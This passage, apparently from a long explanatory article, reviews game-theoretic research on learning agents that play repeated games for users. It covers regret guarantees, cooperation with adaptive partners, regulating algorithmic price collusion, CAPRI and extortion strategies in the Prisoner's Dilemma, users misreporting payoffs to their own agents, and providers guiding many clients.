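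The positive results therefore assume that memory fades. In the main version of this condition, if two histories agree on their last L rounds, the probabilities of any action after them can differ only by a factor between 1 − γᴸ⁺¹ and its inverse, where γ is a constant below 1. Exact tit-for-tat violates this, because its probability of cooperating jumps between 0 and 1 depending on the last move. Liu and colleagues offer three algorithms:

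1. One uses a solver for non-convex optimization problems, which may be intractable. The problem is non-convex because a strategy affects later histories as well as the current payoff, so the probabilities it uses in different rounds multiply together.
2. Another minimizes a simpler quantity, the sum of the gains from changing the strategy in one round at a time. It needs only small gradient steps, but γ must be at most 1/8 when there are two players.
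3. The last treats the most recent M rounds as the state of a Markov game. It requires opponents to change their strategies slowly and every player to give each action some minimum probability.

Under the limit of 1/8, the opponent can reciprocate only weakly. At most, it could cooperate 53% of the time after the agent cooperates and 47% after the agent defects. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by at least 0.2 in the current round, and the opponent's response raises it by less than 0.07 over all later rounds. The agent would therefore do best to defect against every opponent that the second algorithm's guarantee covers.

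The third algorithm can handle a tit-for-tat player that makes a random mistake in 5% of rounds. Always cooperating with that player earns 0.57 a round, compared with 0.24 for always defecting. But the number of rounds it needs grows with the fourth power of the precision, so halving the target regret takes 16 times as many rounds. The second and third algorithms also require information about how the opponent would have responded to every recent history, which a trading partner is unlikely to reveal.

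Liu and colleagues tested the second approach in Stag Hunt. Hunting stag is worthwhile only if the other player does so with probability above 2/3, so two simple gradient learners without memory end up hunting stag from only about two ninths of random starting points. In 10,000 simulations of 100,000 steps each, players with memories of one, two or three rounds ended up hunting stag more often when they minimized the new regret. However, both players used the same algorithm. Stag Hunt is also easier than the Prisoner's Dilemma, because neither player has any external regret when both hunt stag.

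### Partners who adapt

An agent that doesn't know its partner's strategy has a harder problem. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, begin with a game like this one, in which the agent chooses the row and the table shows the user's payoffs:

| | North | South | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| **North** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **South** | 0 | 2 | 1 |

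The partner is one of two kinds. One goes North as long as the agent does, but withdraws for good if the agent ever goes South. The other does the same with the directions reversed. The agent earns 2 points a round if it always goes the partner's way, but only 1 if its first move is wrong. It knows nothing about the partner when it makes that move, so it can do no better than toss a coin. It then expects 1.5 points a round, half a point less than if it had known the partner's strategy, however long the game lasts.

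This strategy is called a grim trigger. A business does much the same thing when it drops a supplier after one missed delivery, though the strategy may seem harsh for a partner who wants to cooperate.

One response is to assume that partners forgive. Daniela de Farias and Nimrod Megiddo's strategic experts algorithm tries strategies for many rounds at a time, gradually lengthens the trials, and mostly follows the strategy with the best average payoff. It can match the best strategy on its list if the partner is flexible. A partner is flexible if, whatever happened before, playing a strategy for s rounds gives an average payoff that is, in expectation, within c/sʳ of that strategy's long-run value, where c and r are constants and r is greater than 1/4.

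Tit-for-tat is flexible, because only its first move in a trial depends on what the agent did earlier. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the average over a trial of s rounds is therefore off by at most 0.8/s. An agent using this method would find that always cooperating earns 0.6 and always defecting earns 0.2, so it would learn to cooperate.

Many ordinary learners are not flexible. Suppose the partner in the North-South game shares the user's payoffs and responds to the agent's average behaviour so far, a rule called fictitious play. If the agent has gone North for 1,000 rounds and then switches to South, the partner keeps going North for about another 1,000. After a 500-round trial, South would seem to be worth nothing, although it would eventually earn 2 a round. A later method by Jan Poland and Marcus Hutter allows the necessary trial length to grow during play, but it must grow more slowly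 than the fourth root of the number of rounds played. The fourth root of 10,000 is only 10, but after 10,000 rounds this partner could take another 10,000 to adjust.

### No method works with every forgiving partner

An agent whose partner uses fictitious play can eventually recover from its earlier actions, at least in games where both players have the same payoffs. If the agent commits to one action for good, its long-run average doesn't depend on what it did before. Loftin and Oliehoek call such partners open-ended, and their main theorem shows that being able to recover in this way isn't enough.

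In the proof, each player chooses one of N options, and the user gets 1 if the choices match and 0 otherwise. With ten options, every learning algorithm has some open-ended partner against which it earns, on average, at least 0.32 less per round than the best fixed option would have earned. As N grows, this minimum shortfall approaches 0.5.

Suppose first that the agent eventually settles on one option. The partner chooses at random until the agent has almost certainly settled. After that, if the agent has settled on the option it was least likely to settle on, the partner matches it. Otherwise, the partner keeps choosing at random. The agent has usually settled on a different option, so the two match in one round in ten.

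If the agent never stops exploring, the partner predicts how long it will stay with its current option, chooses at random for that long, and only then starts to match. The agent nearly always moves on too early. It averages about 0.1, but it would have averaged 1 in the long run by committing to any option. Longer trials don't help, because the partner can predict those too. An agent that decides at random whether to settle or keep exploring would still do badly against at least one of these two partners.

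The user can still be guaranteed a security level of 0.1, because choosing at random matches any partner one time in ten. But no algorithm can promise that the user will get the benefits of cooperation whenever a partner would eventually have provided them.

The theorem allows partners that know the agent's algorithm exactly, and some of the strategies in the proof may be impossible for a computer to carry out. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a computable algorithm could succeed with every computable open-ended partner. A partner with the same goal as the user would also have no reason to use such strategies. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming instead that partners adapt only when it makes sense given what they believe about the agent. For example, a partner certain that the agent will always go North has no reason to use a grim trigger, because always going North is simpler and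 earns as much. They haven't yet turned this idea into an algorithm with a guarantee.

### Low regret as a rule against collusion

When two sellers cooperate, their customers may pay higher prices. If "cooperate" means charging a high price and "defect" means undercutting, tit-for-tat keeps prices high. Hartline describes experiments by Emilio Calvano and colleagues in which pricing algorithms with a one-round memory learned this pattern without being programmed to collude. US antitrust law generally requires evidence of an explicit agreement, which such algorithms never make.

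*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes requiring pricing algorithms to have low swap regret. In one of its examples, two sellers with costs of 0.10 and 0.20 compete for buyers who value each product at anything from 0 to 1. The equilibrium prices are about 0.50 and 0.55, while colluding sellers would charge 0.60 and 0.66. At the collusive prices, a seller has regret because it could earn more by charging less if its rival's price stayed the same. If both sellers have low swap regret, their prices must be close to a correlated equilibrium.

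A seller can meet this standard whatever its rivals do, and can still use private information. Hotels in a business district, for instance, may all charge more on weekdays because that is the best response to higher demand. A regulator can check a seller's swap regret without seeing its source code, using records of its sales and prices, including the probability it gave each price. The seller must experiment enough to reveal what other prices would have earned. Detecting half as much regret takes about four times as much data.

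In some markets, low external regret is enough to prevent high prices. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) cites a result by Uri Nadav and Georgios Piliouras that prices approach the competitive level as the number of no-regret sellers grows. But *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) constructs a market in which one seller steers a mean-based rival towards high prices. Both sellers earn more than they would in any correlated equilibrium, and neither has external regret, so only a test of swap regret would detect the problem.

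A seller can still pass the test by acting as if its costs were higher than they are. Hartline and colleagues simulated sellers that used Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, and had settled on high prices. These sellers failed the test when the regulator had a narrow and accurate estimate of their costs, but appeared competitive when the regulator allowed for much higher costs.

The rule also has to cover every seller. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that prices can stay near the monopoly level when only one of two sellers has low swap regret. Suppose buyers will pay up to $1, production costs nothing and the cheaper seller gets the whole market. Seller A charges $1 in 37% of rounds and otherwise draws a lower price, so that its price is above p with probability 0.37/p for any p from $0.37 up to $1. Seller B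 then earns about $0.37 a round from any price in that range, and A can adjust the probabilities slightly so that B earns most by charging just under $1.

A undercuts B in the other 63% of rounds. Each seller averages about $0.37, and buyers pay about $0.74, although competition would have brought the price close to zero. A makes no threat, because its prices don't depend on anything B does. Neither seller can gain by changing its algorithm, because B is already best responding and B's low swap regret limits A to its Stackelberg value.

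*Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'* (2026) argues that this isn't collusion, because only one seller is behaving non-competitively. Buyers pay the same price whether or not it is called collusion. A test of both sellers would catch A, because A could have earned nearly $1 a round by always charging slightly less than B.

Requiring low swap regret could also end arrangements that benefit customers. In the coffee game, a seller that holds its price at $60 so that the café keeps ordering has a regret of $30 a day, whatever its costs. The low price benefits the café's owner, but it would make the seller fail the test.

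## Which strategies keep a floor and still cooperate?

Guaranteeing a floor doesn't require an agent to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, although guaranteeing low regret does. The security level in this game is 0.2 a round and mutual cooperation yields 0.6, so an agent can cooperate for as long as its partner does, provided it has a safe way to stop cooperating.

### The folk theorem

The general result is called the folk theorem. A player's minmax value is the lowest average payoff the other players can hold it to. If the game is long enough and the players care enough about the future, they can sustain as an equilibrium any pattern of play that gives every player an average payoff above its minmax value. They all follow the pattern, and if one player departs from it, the others hold that player to its minmax value from then on.

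In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the threat is permanent defection, a strategy called a grim trigger. A player who betrays a partner using it gets 1.0 once and at most 0.2 a round afterwards, instead of 0.6 throughout. If the game has a fixed chance of continuing after each round, betrayal gains the player nothing as long as that chance is at least one half. The threat fails if the players know which round is the last, since both will defect in that round, and therefore in the one before it, and so on. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen, 2013) notes that mutual defection is then the only equilibrium. The user's floor holds whether or not the threat works. With a grim trigger, the user's total is never more than 0.2 points below the total that the guaranteed 0.2 a round would give, however long the game lasts and whatever the partner wants.

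The theorem also covers unequal bargains. If the user's agent always cooperates and the partner defects in every second round, the user averages 0.3 and the partner 0.8. Both averages are above 0.2, so a suitable pair of threats can sustain this pattern.

Punishing can also endanger the floor. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it doesn't, because defecting both punishes the partner and protects the user. The café agent's punishment, going back to the catalogue for good after a $90 day, is similarly safe, because the agent loses at most $10 compared with never having left the catalogue. In Chicken, however, a driver can punish the other only by going straight, which risks a payoff of −10. The safe action is to swerve, which guarantees −1 but gives an aggressive opponent its best payoff. Powers and colleagues point out that any agent with a security-level guarantee must eventually swerve almost every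 time against an opponent who always goes straight, so always going straight is the best reply to it. Two agents with that guarantee can therefore never be best replies to each other in Chicken.

### What forgiveness costs

A grim trigger ends cooperation after one lost parcel. A more tolerant agent could cooperate until its partner has defected k times, then defect for good. Each of those k defections earns the user 0 instead of the guaranteed 0.2, so the total shortfall from the floor is at most 0.2k. The shortfall is that large only if the partner never cooperates, because one round of mutual cooperation offsets two defections.

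The table covers a game of 1,000 rounds. In the third column, the partner means to cooperate but defects by mistake in 1% of rounds.

| Betrayals before the agent stops (k) | Largest shortfall from the floor, per round | Chance that cooperation survives honest mistakes | Most a calculating partner can take, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | Below 0.01% | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 46% | 6 |
| 20 | 0.004 | 99.7% | 12 |

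The last column compares the user's total with the 600 points from full cooperation. A partner who knows the rule can betray the agent k − 1 times without ending cooperation, and once more in the final round. Each betrayal lowers the user's total by 0.6 points and raises the partner's by 0.4, so the user loses at most 2% of the 600 points by tolerating 20 betrayals. k can grow with the length of the game without lowering the long-run floor, as long as its share of the rounds tends to zero.

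The user does give up the promise of low regret, because the agent keeps cooperating even with a partner who would never have retaliated.

### Three requirements for a learning agent

A trigger strategy needs a cooperative pattern to start from, and an agent that meets a stranger may not know which pattern to try. Powers and Shoham (2004), in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed that a learning agent should meet three requirements:

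- **Targeted optimality:** against a chosen class of opponents, it earns nearly as much as a best response would.
- **Compatibility:** against a copy of itself, it earns nearly as much as in some Nash equilibrium that no other Nash equilibrium improves on for both players.
- **Safety:** against everyone else, it earns nearly the security level.

The agent must do all this with high probability after a reasonable number of rounds. Their own algorithm targets opponents who draw their moves from a fixed distribution, and it works as follows:

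1. For an opening period, the agent plays its Stackelberg strategy, the mixture that pays best if the opponent responds optimally.
2. During a second period, if that strategy is earning less than it should, the agent switches with some probability to a best response to the opponent's record. The randomness allows one of two copies to give way while the other holds firm.
3. The agent then settles on a plan. If the opponent's recent moves have the same frequencies as its opening moves, the agent plays a best response to them. Otherwise it keeps the Stackelberg strategy if that is working, and responds to the opponent's recent moves if not.
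4. Whenever its average falls too far below the security level, it plays its maxmin strategy for a while.

The number of rounds needed grows with the cube of the precision, so halving the permitted shortfall requires eight times as many rounds. Powers and Shoham tested the algorithm against ten others in a large collection of games, with 200,000 rounds per match. Over the last 20,000 rounds, it had the highest average score against every opponent except a copy of itself, against which it came a close second. But it always gave way to a stubborn opponent, so it missed the better outcome in games like Chicken.

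But this algorithm defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Defecting is the best response to any fixed distribution of moves, and the only Nash equilibrium of a single round is mutual defection, so 0.2 is enough to meet even the compatibility requirement.

Powers and Shoham (2005), in *Learning against opponents with bounded memory*, addressed this by extending the target class to opponents who respond to the last few rounds. Their new algorithm, Manipulator, also replaces the opening with Godfather, a strategy that applies the folk theorem directly. Godfather picks an outcome that gives both players more than their security levels and plays its part. If the opponent doesn't play the other part, Godfather holds the opponent to its security level until it does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this amounts to tit-for-tat.

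In self-play, Manipulator earned more than any other algorithm tested, and it had the best average in nearly every game. Godfather alone did better in the Prisoner's Dilemma because it did not explore, so its message was clearer. Manipulator was weaker in games such as rock-paper-scissors, where there is no bargain to offer. Its training period also grows quickly with the opponent's memory. If the agent has ten actions and the opponent remembers three rounds, the agent has 1,000 three-move sequences to try.

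In their later paper, Powers and colleagues raised the standard for copies, which must now reach an outcome that no other outcome in the game improves on for both. This rules out mutual defection. In the version for many players, copies recognize each other by playing one action for a set number of rounds and then another, a pattern that an opponent drawing its actions from a fixed distribution is very unlikely to produce by chance. They then agree on a repeating cycle of moves, exclude any player whose conduct causes the payoffs to fall short, and fall back on maxmin play if nobody is left to cooperate with. Powers and colleagues promise only the security level against strangers, because a promise of low regret can conflict with efficient play between copies.

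### Agreed schedules with a fallback

If two agents can agree on a pattern of play in advance, they don't have to discover it. Brown and colleagues show how to combine such an agreement with a regret guarantee. The agents divide the game into gradually longer windows, and in each window they play every combination of actions for its agreed share of the rounds, in a fixed order. If the pattern is one third each of three combinations, a window of 100 rounds contains 33 of each. Rounding matters less as the windows lengthen, so the overall proportions approach the agreed ones.

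Each agent counts the other's departures from the schedule and, after a set number, switches permanently to an ordinary regret-minimizing algorithm. This limit must grow more slowly than the length of the game. With payoffs between 0 and 1, for instance, 100 departures in 10,000 rounds add at most 0.01 per round to the agent's regret. The agent therefore keeps its guarantee against any opponent and still reaches the agreed pattern with a willing partner.

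The agents can use this method to take turns in Chicken, because taking turns leaves neither driver with any regret. They can't use it for mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each agent would build up 0.4 of external regret every round, breaking the promise of low regret even if both followed the schedule perfectly. No other construction can avoid this, because if both agents have low regret, their record of play must approach a pattern in which neither has any.

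The obstacle disappears if the agents promise only the security level. They can then run the same schedule, with maxmin play as the fallback, and achieve any pattern that gives each of them more than the security level.

The choice of fallback also affects whether a selfish partner keeps to the schedule. Suppose the café and the seller agree on a crate a day at $60. The seller gains by breaking the agreement if the café then falls back on a no-swap-regret algorithm, but not if it falls back permanently on the catalogue. The user's long-run floor is $20 a day either way.

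### Friendly rivals

Tit-for-tat needs no agreement and never lets its opponent get more than one betrayal ahead, but it does badly when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns betraying each other until the next accident. Over a long game with occasional mistakes, they spend a quarter of their time in each of the four outcomes and average 0.45 rather than 0.6.

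Murase and Baek looked for strategies without this flaw in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (2020). They call a strategy efficient if two players who use it cooperate almost all the time when mistakes are very rare. A strategy is defensible if, when there are no mistakes, its long-run average payoff is never below its opponent's, whatever the opponent does. A friendly rival is both efficient and defensible. This is difficult to achieve because the agent must forgive an accidental defection and punish a deliberate one without being able to tell them apart.

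A strategy is defensible if, in every cycle of play that an opponent could bring about, the agent cooperates alone no more often than the opponent does. This test works because the two players' payoffs differ only in rounds where one cooperates and the other defects.

No strategy that remembers just one round and doesn't randomize is a friendly rival. Of the 65,536 such strategies that remember two rounds, 7,639 are efficient and 2,144 are defensible, but only eight are both. With a memory of three rounds there are about seven trillion friendly rivals, which is still only about one strategy in 2.6 million. Murase and Baek picked out one of these, CAPRI, because people can follow its rules:

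1. Cooperate after mutual cooperation.
2. Accept punishment after defecting by mistake.
3. Punish a defection from mutual cooperation by defecting once.
4. Recover cooperation if either player cooperates during mutual defection.
5. In all other cases, defect.

If both players use CAPRI, a mistake by the partner plays out like this:

| Round | Agent | Partner | User's payoff | Partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
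| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | Cooperates | Defects by mistake | 0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | Defects | Cooperates | 1.0 | 0 |
| 4 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The mistake lowers each player's total payoff over two rounds by 0.2. If the partner defects again in round 3 instead of accepting the punishment, the agent keeps defecting. To restart cooperation, the partner must first cooperate while the agent defects, which gives back what the partner took.

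The agent can announce that it uses CAPRI, because knowing the rules doesn't help an opponent get ahead. The announcement may help, since a partner can do no better than adopt the same rules. In simulated populations whose members copied successful strategies, CAPRI became the most common strategy under almost all the conditions Murase and Baek tried. The problem is harder with more than two players, because a friendly rival must then remember at least as many rounds as there are players. Murase and Baek knew of no friendly rival for games with more than three players.

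### Extortion

Always defecting is also defensible, so never falling behind is a weak promise on its own. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found strategies that meet it in a more aggressive way. Their examples use payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one player defects. An extortioner can ensure that its gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is, say, three times its opponent's gain. It needs to remember only the last round:

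| Last round (extortioner, opponent) | Extortioner's gain minus three times the opponent's | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 6 = −4 | 11/13 |
| Cooperated, defected | −1 − 12 = −13 | 1/2 |
| Defected, cooperated | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 |

The last column gives the extortioner's chance of cooperating next, which is its last move (1 if it cooperated, 0 if it defected) plus the middle column divided by 26. Over a long game, the extortioner's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling, so the amounts added must average zero. The middle column must then average zero too, which means the extortioner's average gain is three times its opponent's. The opponent can't avoid this by using a longer memory or changing strategy quickly.

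The opponent's best reply is to cooperate every time. It then averages about 1.91, while the extortioner gets 3.73. In Press and Dyson's simulations, opponents who kept making small changes that raised their own payoff always ended up cooperating every time. An opponent who expects the extortioner to adapt can instead refuse and hope for a better offer.

Adami and Hintze (2012) replied in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* that extortioners would not last in an evolving population. When two of them meet, each tries to gain three times as much as the other, so both gain nothing. Stewart and Plotkin (2013) found in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* that evolution instead favours generous strategies, except in very small populations. These use the same mathematics, but measure payoffs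 relative to the payoff for mutual cooperation. If play falls short of full cooperation, the generous player bears more of the loss.

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 people each played 60 rounds against a computer program without knowing what they faced. The two extortionate programs earned more than their human opponents, but only €0.19 and €0.21 a round. The two generous programs each earned about €0.24 a round, though this was less than their opponents earned. People cooperated in 34% of rounds against extortion and 68% against generosity, even though both kinds of program rewarded cooperation about equally. Many in effect paid to punish the extortioner. Cooperating 10 percentage points less often with the stronger extortioner cost a person about €0.01 a round and the program about €0.03.

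That resistance may weaken when people deal with software. In a later experiment, reported in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people knew they were playing a computer and played for longer. Extortion earned more than generosity, and more than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than mutual cooperation would have earned them.

*Outlearning extortioners* (Chen and Fu, 2023) describes "unbending" strategies. The more an extortioner demands from a player using one, the less it earns, so its best choice is an equal split. One unbending strategy is win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one. Several generous strategies are also unbending. But resisting extortion does not guarantee a floor, as the long-run averages below for our usual Prisoner's Dilemma show. The generous strategy is the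 stronger of the two in the 2014 experiment.

| Strategy | Against a player who always defects | Against a copy, with very rare mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Extortion | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Generous strategy | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| CAPRI | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates every other round with a player who always defects, and the generous strategy does so in about 31% of rounds. Both therefore leave the user below the security level as long as the other player keeps defecting.

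### Never behind, but not always safe

In our usual Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that never falls behind its opponent also has a floor of 0.2. When the players betray each other equally often, each averages 0.5 over those rounds, well above the payoff for mutual defection.

This link does not hold in some other versions of the game. Chen and Fu consider payoffs of 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 2 for a lone defector and −3 for a lone cooperator. Always defecting guarantees at least 0. But if an opponent alternates between cooperating and defecting, tit-for-tat does the same one round later, and both players average −0.5. If the opponent cooperates in exactly one round out of four, CAPRI cooperates in the round after each of these, and both average −0.25. Neither strategy ever falls behind, but each leaves its user worse off than always defecting would. Extortioners can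 do even worse in this game, because an extortioner with a factor of three loses three times as much as its opponent when both are below 0.

An agent that refuses to earn less than its opponent can also miss earnings it could have had safely. Suppose CAPRI meets an extortioner with a fixed strategy in the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The extortioner keeps its gain, measured above the mutual-defection payoff of 1, at three times CAPRI's. Because CAPRI never earns less than its opponent, neither can gain anything. The user gets 1 a round, whereas always cooperating would have earned 1.91. Holding out makes sense if the extortioner might lower its demand, but not if its strategy is fixed.

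Comparing payoffs makes even less sense when the two sides have different roles. At $60 a crate, the café's owner gains $40 and the seller gains $20, but the owner's welfare doesn't depend on which gain is larger. A user who wants protection from loss needs an absolute floor, which the agent can enforce by tracking the user's own average payoff and switching to maxmin play when it falls too low.

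### Learning how a population cooperates

Most partners will be neither copies of the user's agent nor parties to an agreement with it, but they may still have habits that let them cooperate with one another. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate*, ask whether an agent can learn those habits by watching. They assume that every partner in the population has low external regret against any opponent, and that any two partners do nearly as well together as in some Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both of them.

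In one such population, two members spend the first few rounds telling each other their private payoffs in code through their moves, then play an equilibrium that their shared convention assigns to those payoffs. If a member can't decode the other's moves, or its own regret grows too large, it switches to exponential weights for the rest of the game.

With two actions per round, an outsider guessing a ten-round handshake at random would be right one time in 1,024. Counting both players' moves, there are about a million possible openings, and an agent that has seen only half of them will still fail about half the time. The assumptions that members of the population have low regret and can coordinate both matter too. Without coordination, members with low regret may all settle into poor patterns, and the agent couldn't learn a better one by watching them. If they coordinate but don't keep their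 regret low, a single wrong move could lead to permanent punishment, so the agent would have to imitate them perfectly.

When both assumptions hold, the agent can imitate members for a short opening period and then rely on the partner's low regret:

1. It studies records of members playing each other, including their private payoffs.
2. It imitates a member for the first few rounds, long enough to reach a good joint pattern.
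3. It picks one of the partner's actions at random, in proportion to how often the partner used it, and works out its own mix of moves in the rounds where the partner took that action.
4. It plays that mix for the rest of the game. A partner with low regret learns to respond well to it, and on average does almost as well as it did under the opening pattern.

The amount of data needed grows exponentially with the length of the imitation period, rather than the length of the whole game. With two actions, two possible sets of private payoffs and five rounds of imitation, the bound on the error from imperfect imitation falls below 0.1 after about 36 million recorded games. Imitating a member throughout a 100-round game would require more than 10⁶⁰ recorded games.

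This kind of cooperation helps in games with several equilibria, where strangers might otherwise settle on a bad one. It doesn't solve the Prisoner's Dilemma, because members of the population must have low regret and so end up defecting. The guarantee also concerns the partner's payoff rather than the user's. Loftin and colleagues measure success by how far the partner falls short of its worst acceptable equilibrium. They expect that what is good for the partner will usually be good for the agent too, but the method doesn't ensure this. Once the agent has committed to its mix of moves, a partner's response could leave the user below the security level, so the agent would still need a separate rule for falling back on maxmin play.

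## What changes when the player acts for someone else?

An agent's guarantees cover only the payoffs it was given, which may not be the user's true ones. Suppose the café's owner forgets to mention a discount, so the agent believes the catalogue charges $95 a crate when it actually charges $80. The agent then always orders from the seller, because that looks better at either of the seller's prices. By its own figures, the agent has no regret and never falls below its security level of $10 a day. But if the seller charges $90 every day, the owner gets $10 a day instead of the $20 the catalogue would have given.

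That owner made a mistake. Other users may misinform their agents on purpose, because it can pay.

### Misleading one's own agent

*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies users who each report their payoffs to a no-regret agent and then let the agents play many rounds. The users are in effect playing a second game, in which each chooses what to report and receives their true average payoff from the agents' play. Honesty may not be the best choice in this game, because a false report changes how the user's agent plays, and therefore how the other agents learn to play.

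In one of their examples, rescaled here to round numbers, two firms sell the same product. Each firm's agent chooses a quantity every round, and the price in dollars is 120 minus the total number of units. A unit really costs either firm $60 to make.

| Unit costs the firms report | Units made | Price | True profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 and $60 | 20 and 20 | $80 | $400 and $400 |
| $45 and $60 | 30 and 15 | $75 | $450 and $225 |
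| $48 and $48 | 24 and 24 | $72 | $288 and $288 |

A firm that understates its costs makes its agent overproduce, and the rival's agent learns to cut back. Against an honest rival, a firm does best by reporting a cost of $45. When both firms misreport, they each settle on a reported cost of $48, and both earn less than if they had told the truth.

The firm that reports $45 also gives up its agent's guarantees. Against a rival making 15 units, the best quantity at the true cost is 22.5, which would earn $506.25. The agent therefore has a true regret of $56.25 a round, although its regret is zero at the reported cost. The firm can accept this, because the rival would have made more than 15 units if the agent had made only 22.5. More seriously, the firm loses the floor on its profit. An agent given the true cost can always avoid a loss by making nothing. But if a rival makes 60 units every round,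 an agent given the $45 cost learns to make 7.5 units, which sell for $52.50 each, and the firm loses $56.25 a round indefinitely.

A false report can also help both sides. Kolumbus and Nisan consider a user with a dominant action, meaning one that is best whatever the others do. They prove that this user gains by misreporting whenever the user's Stackelberg outcome differs from the honest equilibrium, as long as the agent accepts a wide enough range of reports. The seller in the coffee game is nearly in this position, since charging $90 never earns it less than charging $60. With honest reports, two no-regret agents end up with no sales. The seller could instead tell its agent that every day at $90 costs an extra $40. The agent would then always charge $60, the café's agent would learn to order, and the seller would earn $20 a day and the café $40. No false report helps in the Prisoner's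 Dilemma, because an honest opponent's agent learns to defect whatever the user's agent does.

### Honesty in auctions

In a second-price auction, people who bid for themselves can do no better than to bid what the item is worth to them. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) shows that reporting this value truthfully may not be the best choice when people use bidding agents that run exponential weights. Suppose one user reports a value of $1 and the other $0.50, and neither agent bids above the reported value. The first agent soon learns to bid more than $0.50 every time. The second agent then earns nothing no matter what it bids, so its weights stop changing and its bids stay scattered between zero and $0.50. In simulations, the winner pays about $0.27 on average.

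Now suppose the item is worth only $0.40 to the first user. An honest report loses every auction, while a report of $1 wins them all and gains the user about 13 cents each time. But the agent no longer protects the user from overpaying. If the rival reports $0.90 instead of $0.50, the average price is at least about $0.45, and the user loses money on every item.

In first-price auctions, by contrast, no user gains in the long run by misreporting their value if both agents are mean-based and their play settles down. The user with the higher reported value then wins and pays roughly the other user's reported value. If the other user reports 50 cents, a user who values the item at 40 cents but reports $1 would buy it for about 50 cents. People who bid for themselves in such auctions, however, have good reason to bid less than their true value. Agents with no swap regret reach the same result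 without the assumption that play settles down.

When two advertising slots are sold at first prices, honest reporting is again not a user's best strategy. Kolumbus and Nisan consider two users who both value a click at $1, where the lower slot gets half as many clicks. In equilibrium, one user exaggerates as much as possible and the other reports about $0.54. Together they keep 89% of the total value, compared with 69% when both are honest. Each would rather be the one who exaggerates, but both lose money if both do. Kolumbus and Nisan base this prediction on a pattern of bids that they observed in simulations but could not derive.

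### One provider with many clients

A provider may also have its own reasons to sacrifice a user's interests. In online advertising, for example, one bidding platform can represent several advertisers who want the same slot. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game between providers. Clients play many copies of an ordinary game at once, against random opponents, and each client follows one provider's instructions. Each provider guides a known share of the clients in each role, such as buyer or seller, and its payoff is the sum of its clients' payoffs.

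If every provider serves only one role, the possible equilibria are the same as in the ordinary game. This changes when a provider's clients can meet each other. In one example, a large provider guides 90% of the players in our usual Prisoner's Dilemma, on a different scale, and a small one guides the rest. In the only equilibrium, the large provider tells all its clients to cooperate and the small one tells all its clients to defect. The large provider's clients average 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and the small provider's average 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92.

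Any single client of the large provider could also get 0.92 by ignoring the instruction and defecting. The provider has no reason to allow this, because the client would gain 0.38 but cause the provider's other clients to lose an average of 0.54.

Here the large provider's clients still do much better than the 0.2 they could secure alone, but a small change in the payoffs can leave some of them with less than that. Suppose a lone defector gets 1.3 instead of 1.0. One defector and one cooperator now earn 1.3 in total, more than the 1.2 from mutual cooperation. The large provider therefore does best to tell all its clients in one role to cooperate and all those in the other to defect. This raises its average to about 0.60 per client, but the cooperators get 0 in every round. If clients swapped roles at random, this would even out over time. But a client who is always in the cooperating role,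 such as the buyer, would be better off with no provider.

For repeated rounds, Shaki and colleagues prove a version of the folk theorem in which each provider's total replaces a player's payoff. If each agreed total exceeds that provider's minmax value, the providers can come as close as they like to the agreed totals, and none can gain more than a small amount by departing from the plan.

The example is a heist by a planner, a burglar and a driver. Under questioning, each names one of the other two. If each is named once, all three go free and get $0. If two name the third, that person pays $2,100 and the other two get $1,000 each. Three providers each guide 80% of the clients in one role and 10% in each of the others. They can keep everyone free by having planners name burglars, burglars name drivers and drivers name planners. In a single round, though, the provider that mainly serves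 burglars would gain by having them name the planner instead.

The difficulty is that providers can see what clients did but not who advised them. If 1% too many burglars name the planner, any of the three providers might be responsible. The proof solves this as follows:

1. The providers take turns being under review while they all follow the agreed instructions.
2. At secret random times, the provider under review sends its clients a test instruction that visibly changes their behaviour.
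3. If behaviour ever changes by more than this provider could have caused, someone else must be cheating, and the review moves to the next provider. A regular cheat is likely to coincide with a test sooner or later.
4. If changes come too often but are never that large, the others punish the provider under review for a set number of rounds.

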